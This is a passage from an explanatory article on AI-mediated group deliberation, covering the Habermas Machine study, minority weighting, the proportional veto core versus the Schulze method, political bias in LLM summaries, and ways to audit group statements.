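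To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators' statements, but participants still endorsed them more after adjustment for length. The human mediators were amateurs and the AI is now old, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would compare with current models.

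The evidence that the AI's statements were fairer is weaker than the article's summary suggests. According to the summary, outside readers rated them higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, 155 outside readers thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

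### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the majority and the minority influenced each statement. They used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement with a proposal, then estimated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position.

Suppose Frank has left the voter-identification chat. On a scale from 0 (against the requirement) to 1 (for it), Ann, Bill and Carol are at 0.8, and Dan and Eve are at 0.2. A statement at 0.56 gives the minority, Dan and Eve, a weight of 0.4, which matches their share of the group (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). If the critiques move the statement to 0.50, the minority's weight rises to 0.5.

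In the experiments, minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to critique it, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

The measure is rough, since positions on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in how participants rated their own views. A good compromise may also be something nobody proposed, such as making all identification cards free, which a mixture of the original opinions can't represent well.

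Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the statement is for. If legislators will use it to learn how opinion in the group was divided, giving a minority more than its share misinforms them. If it is meant to be a compromise everyone can accept, there is a good case for the extra weight, because the majority's view already dominates the first draft. The majority doesn't seem to have minded much. Participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time, so even if everyone in the minority preferred it, about half of the majority must have too. But if participants learn that complaints change the text, they have a reason to exaggerate them, and the side that complains more will gain.

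A statement that leans toward one side doesn't necessarily move opinions toward that side. The revised statements gave the minority extra weight, yet the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in only 20 to 26 percent.

None of this shows whether the system treats left and right alike. The minority is whoever holds the less common position on a given question, so the same person can be in the majority on taxes and in the minority on immigration. Suppose left-wing minorities got a weight of 0.42 and right-wing minorities 0.30, with equally many groups of each kind. The average minority weight would still be 0.36, but across all the groups, including those where each side was the majority, the left would have an average weight of 0.56 and the right 0.44.

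The study's closest check for political bias comes from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After the discussions, opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support grew for reducing the prison population (from 60 to 75 percent), making asylum easier to get (39 to 51), raising the minimum wage, reaching net zero emissions and encouraging national pride (42 to 57). The British left more often favours the first four, while the right more often favours encouraging national pride.

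The researchers found no significant link between how often the statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved towards it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so a link could still exist. The test also compares groups with each other, so it would miss a lean that was the same in all of them.

### Protecting a minority from the vote

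An average weight of 0.36 doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is a poor way to find common ground because even a slight majority can override everyone else. They propose choosing from the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the theory of voting that gives every group of participants a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a statement if:

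share of drafts that all its members like better > 1 − group's share of participants

The core contains the statements that no group can block. For example, two people out of five can block a statement if both prefer more than 60 percent of the drafts to it.

Suppose the AI writes 16 drafts for Ann, Bill, Carol, Dan and Eve, but they are all copies of two statements:

- **Statement A:** The state should require photo identification to prevent fraud.
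- **Statement B:** The state should make identification cards free, but we disagree about whether to require them.

The three supporters, Ann, Bill and Carol, prefer A, and the two opponents, Dan and Eve, prefer B. If 4 of the drafts are A and 12 are B, the Schulze method still picks A by three votes to two, because it ignores the number of copies. Under the proportional veto, Dan and Eve can block A, since B makes up 75 percent of the drafts. Ann, Bill and Carol can't block B, because A makes up only 25 percent and would have to make up more than 40.

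The group could reach the same result by having each person strike out their three least favourite remaining drafts. Dan and Eve have six strikes between them, which is enough to remove every copy of A. After all 15 strikes, one copy of B is left.

| Drafts of A | Drafts of B | Schulze method | Proportional veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | A | B |
| 8 | 8 | A | A |

The second row shows how much the minority's protection depends on the mix of drafts. With equal numbers of A and B, Dan and Eve can no longer block A. If the drafting model leaned towards one party, it might write more drafts that suited that party, which would strengthen its supporters' veto whenever they were outnumbered. The Schulze method avoids this problem, but it gives the minority no veto. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, 99 statements are neutral and one insults a minority, and the insult wins if a slight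 majority prefers it. They accept that a proportional veto works only if the participants find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable.

In their simulations, the Schulze method usually came close to satisfying the guarantee. The researchers measured how far the blocking threshold would have to rise before no group could block the winning statement. On abortion, the average rise needed was 0.011 for the Schulze method, 0.001 for a veto-based rule and 0.061 for a statement picked at random. The voters were AI-generated characters, so real groups may differ. Common-ground statements that a GPT model wrote for conservative voters only were sometimes worse than a random choice. The researchers expected models to struggle with any group that leaned strongly one way, so this result doesn't by itself indicate a left-wing lean.

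Other systems change who writes the drafts or how many statements the group produces. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents represent the participants and can add a draft if an important position seems to be missing, but the system still picks a single winner by the Schulze method. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes *generative social choice*, which produces a set of statements that represents the participants proportionally. Dan and Eve could then have their own statement, but the group would no longer have a single text that everyone agreed on.

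### Political bias in summaries

Studies of summaries have compared political sides more directly. Cunningham and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006. For each speaker, another model reconstructed their position from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Unlike the standard measure, this method heavily penalises a summary that swaps two people's views. It also distinguishes leaving someone out from misrepresenting them.

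The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties' members said. The comparison adjusts for speaking order but not for how clear or detailed the speeches were, so politics may not be the only cause of the gap. Speaking order had a large effect, with most models underrepresenting people who spoke in the middle of a debate. If Ann, Bill and Carol spoke in the middle, a model with no political lean could still underrepresent the supporters. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't significantly reduce this effect. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries did, but the party differences remained.

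Summaries can also tone down one side more than the other. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries reduced the slant of 33 percent of right-leaning articles and 28 percent of left-leaning ones. With Microsoft's Edge browser, the figures were 53 and 30 percent, while Perplexity's Comet showed no significant difference. The right-leaning articles may have had more slant to remove. This may be useful in a news summary, but a group statement that removed slant unevenly would weaken one side's message more than the other's.

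AI summaries can also be unfair to people in the middle. Huang and colleagues found that 13 openly available models tended to under-represent centrist sources and over-represent partisan ones. Larger models were not consistently fairer. The models also changed the tone in which the sources described people and organisations, and none of the instructions or selection methods that the researchers tried fixed this. These models are now well behind the best, but an auditor should still check whether a group statement leaves out undecided participants.

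For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion and rated how well an AI summary represented it. The researchers trained a scoring model on these ratings and used it to evaluate 18 language models. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM judge. In a test with 1,000 opinions on tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for representing everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 for opinions on how AI changes people's lives.

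These minorities aren't political sides either, because a supporter and an opponent of tariffs could each feel outnumbered. Very different tasks may explain why the result seems to contradict the Habermas Machine's extra weight for minorities. The 18 models summarised 1,000 opinions at once, while the Habermas Machine worked with about five people and gave minorities extra weight only after they had criticised the first statement. A round of critiques may therefore be one of the simplest ways to protect an outnumbered side.

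### Auditing a group statement

As with Liu and colleagues' learned rules, a partisan audit would have to test each side when it is in the minority. People from both sides would also have to agree on a list of each side's points before anyone sees the statement. The auditor can then count how many of each side's points appear in the statement, ask the participants whether the wording is accurate, and compare the two sides' endorsement of the statement before and after the critiques.

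The auditor would also need the unused drafts, the predicted rankings and the votes. Suppose the final statement leaves out Eve's point about people without documents. If none of the 16 drafts included it, the fault lies in the drafting. If several drafts included it and Dan and Eve preferred those drafts, but the system predicted that they wouldn't, the fault lies in the predictions. If the predictions were right but the three supporters outvoted Dan and Eve, the cause is the voting rule.

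Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes tracing each clause to the participants it came from by removing a contribution and generating the statement again. The auditor should repeat this several times. If the clause about free cards disappears whenever Dan's message is missing, it probably came from him. Zaghouani would also let participants challenge clauses that misrepresent them. An auditor could compare how many challenges from each side turn out to be justified, but a raw count would partly reflect how much each side trusts the system.

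Researchers could start with the Habermas Machine's public data by marking which answer to each question is more left-wing, but they could detect only a large difference between the weights of left-wing and right-wing minorities. The minority's weight of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.03, based on roughly 800 rounds in which participants initially disagreed. If the left was the minority in half of those rounds and the right in the other half, the difference between their weights would have a margin of error of about 0.12. Reducing that to 0.05 would take around 4,500 rounds.
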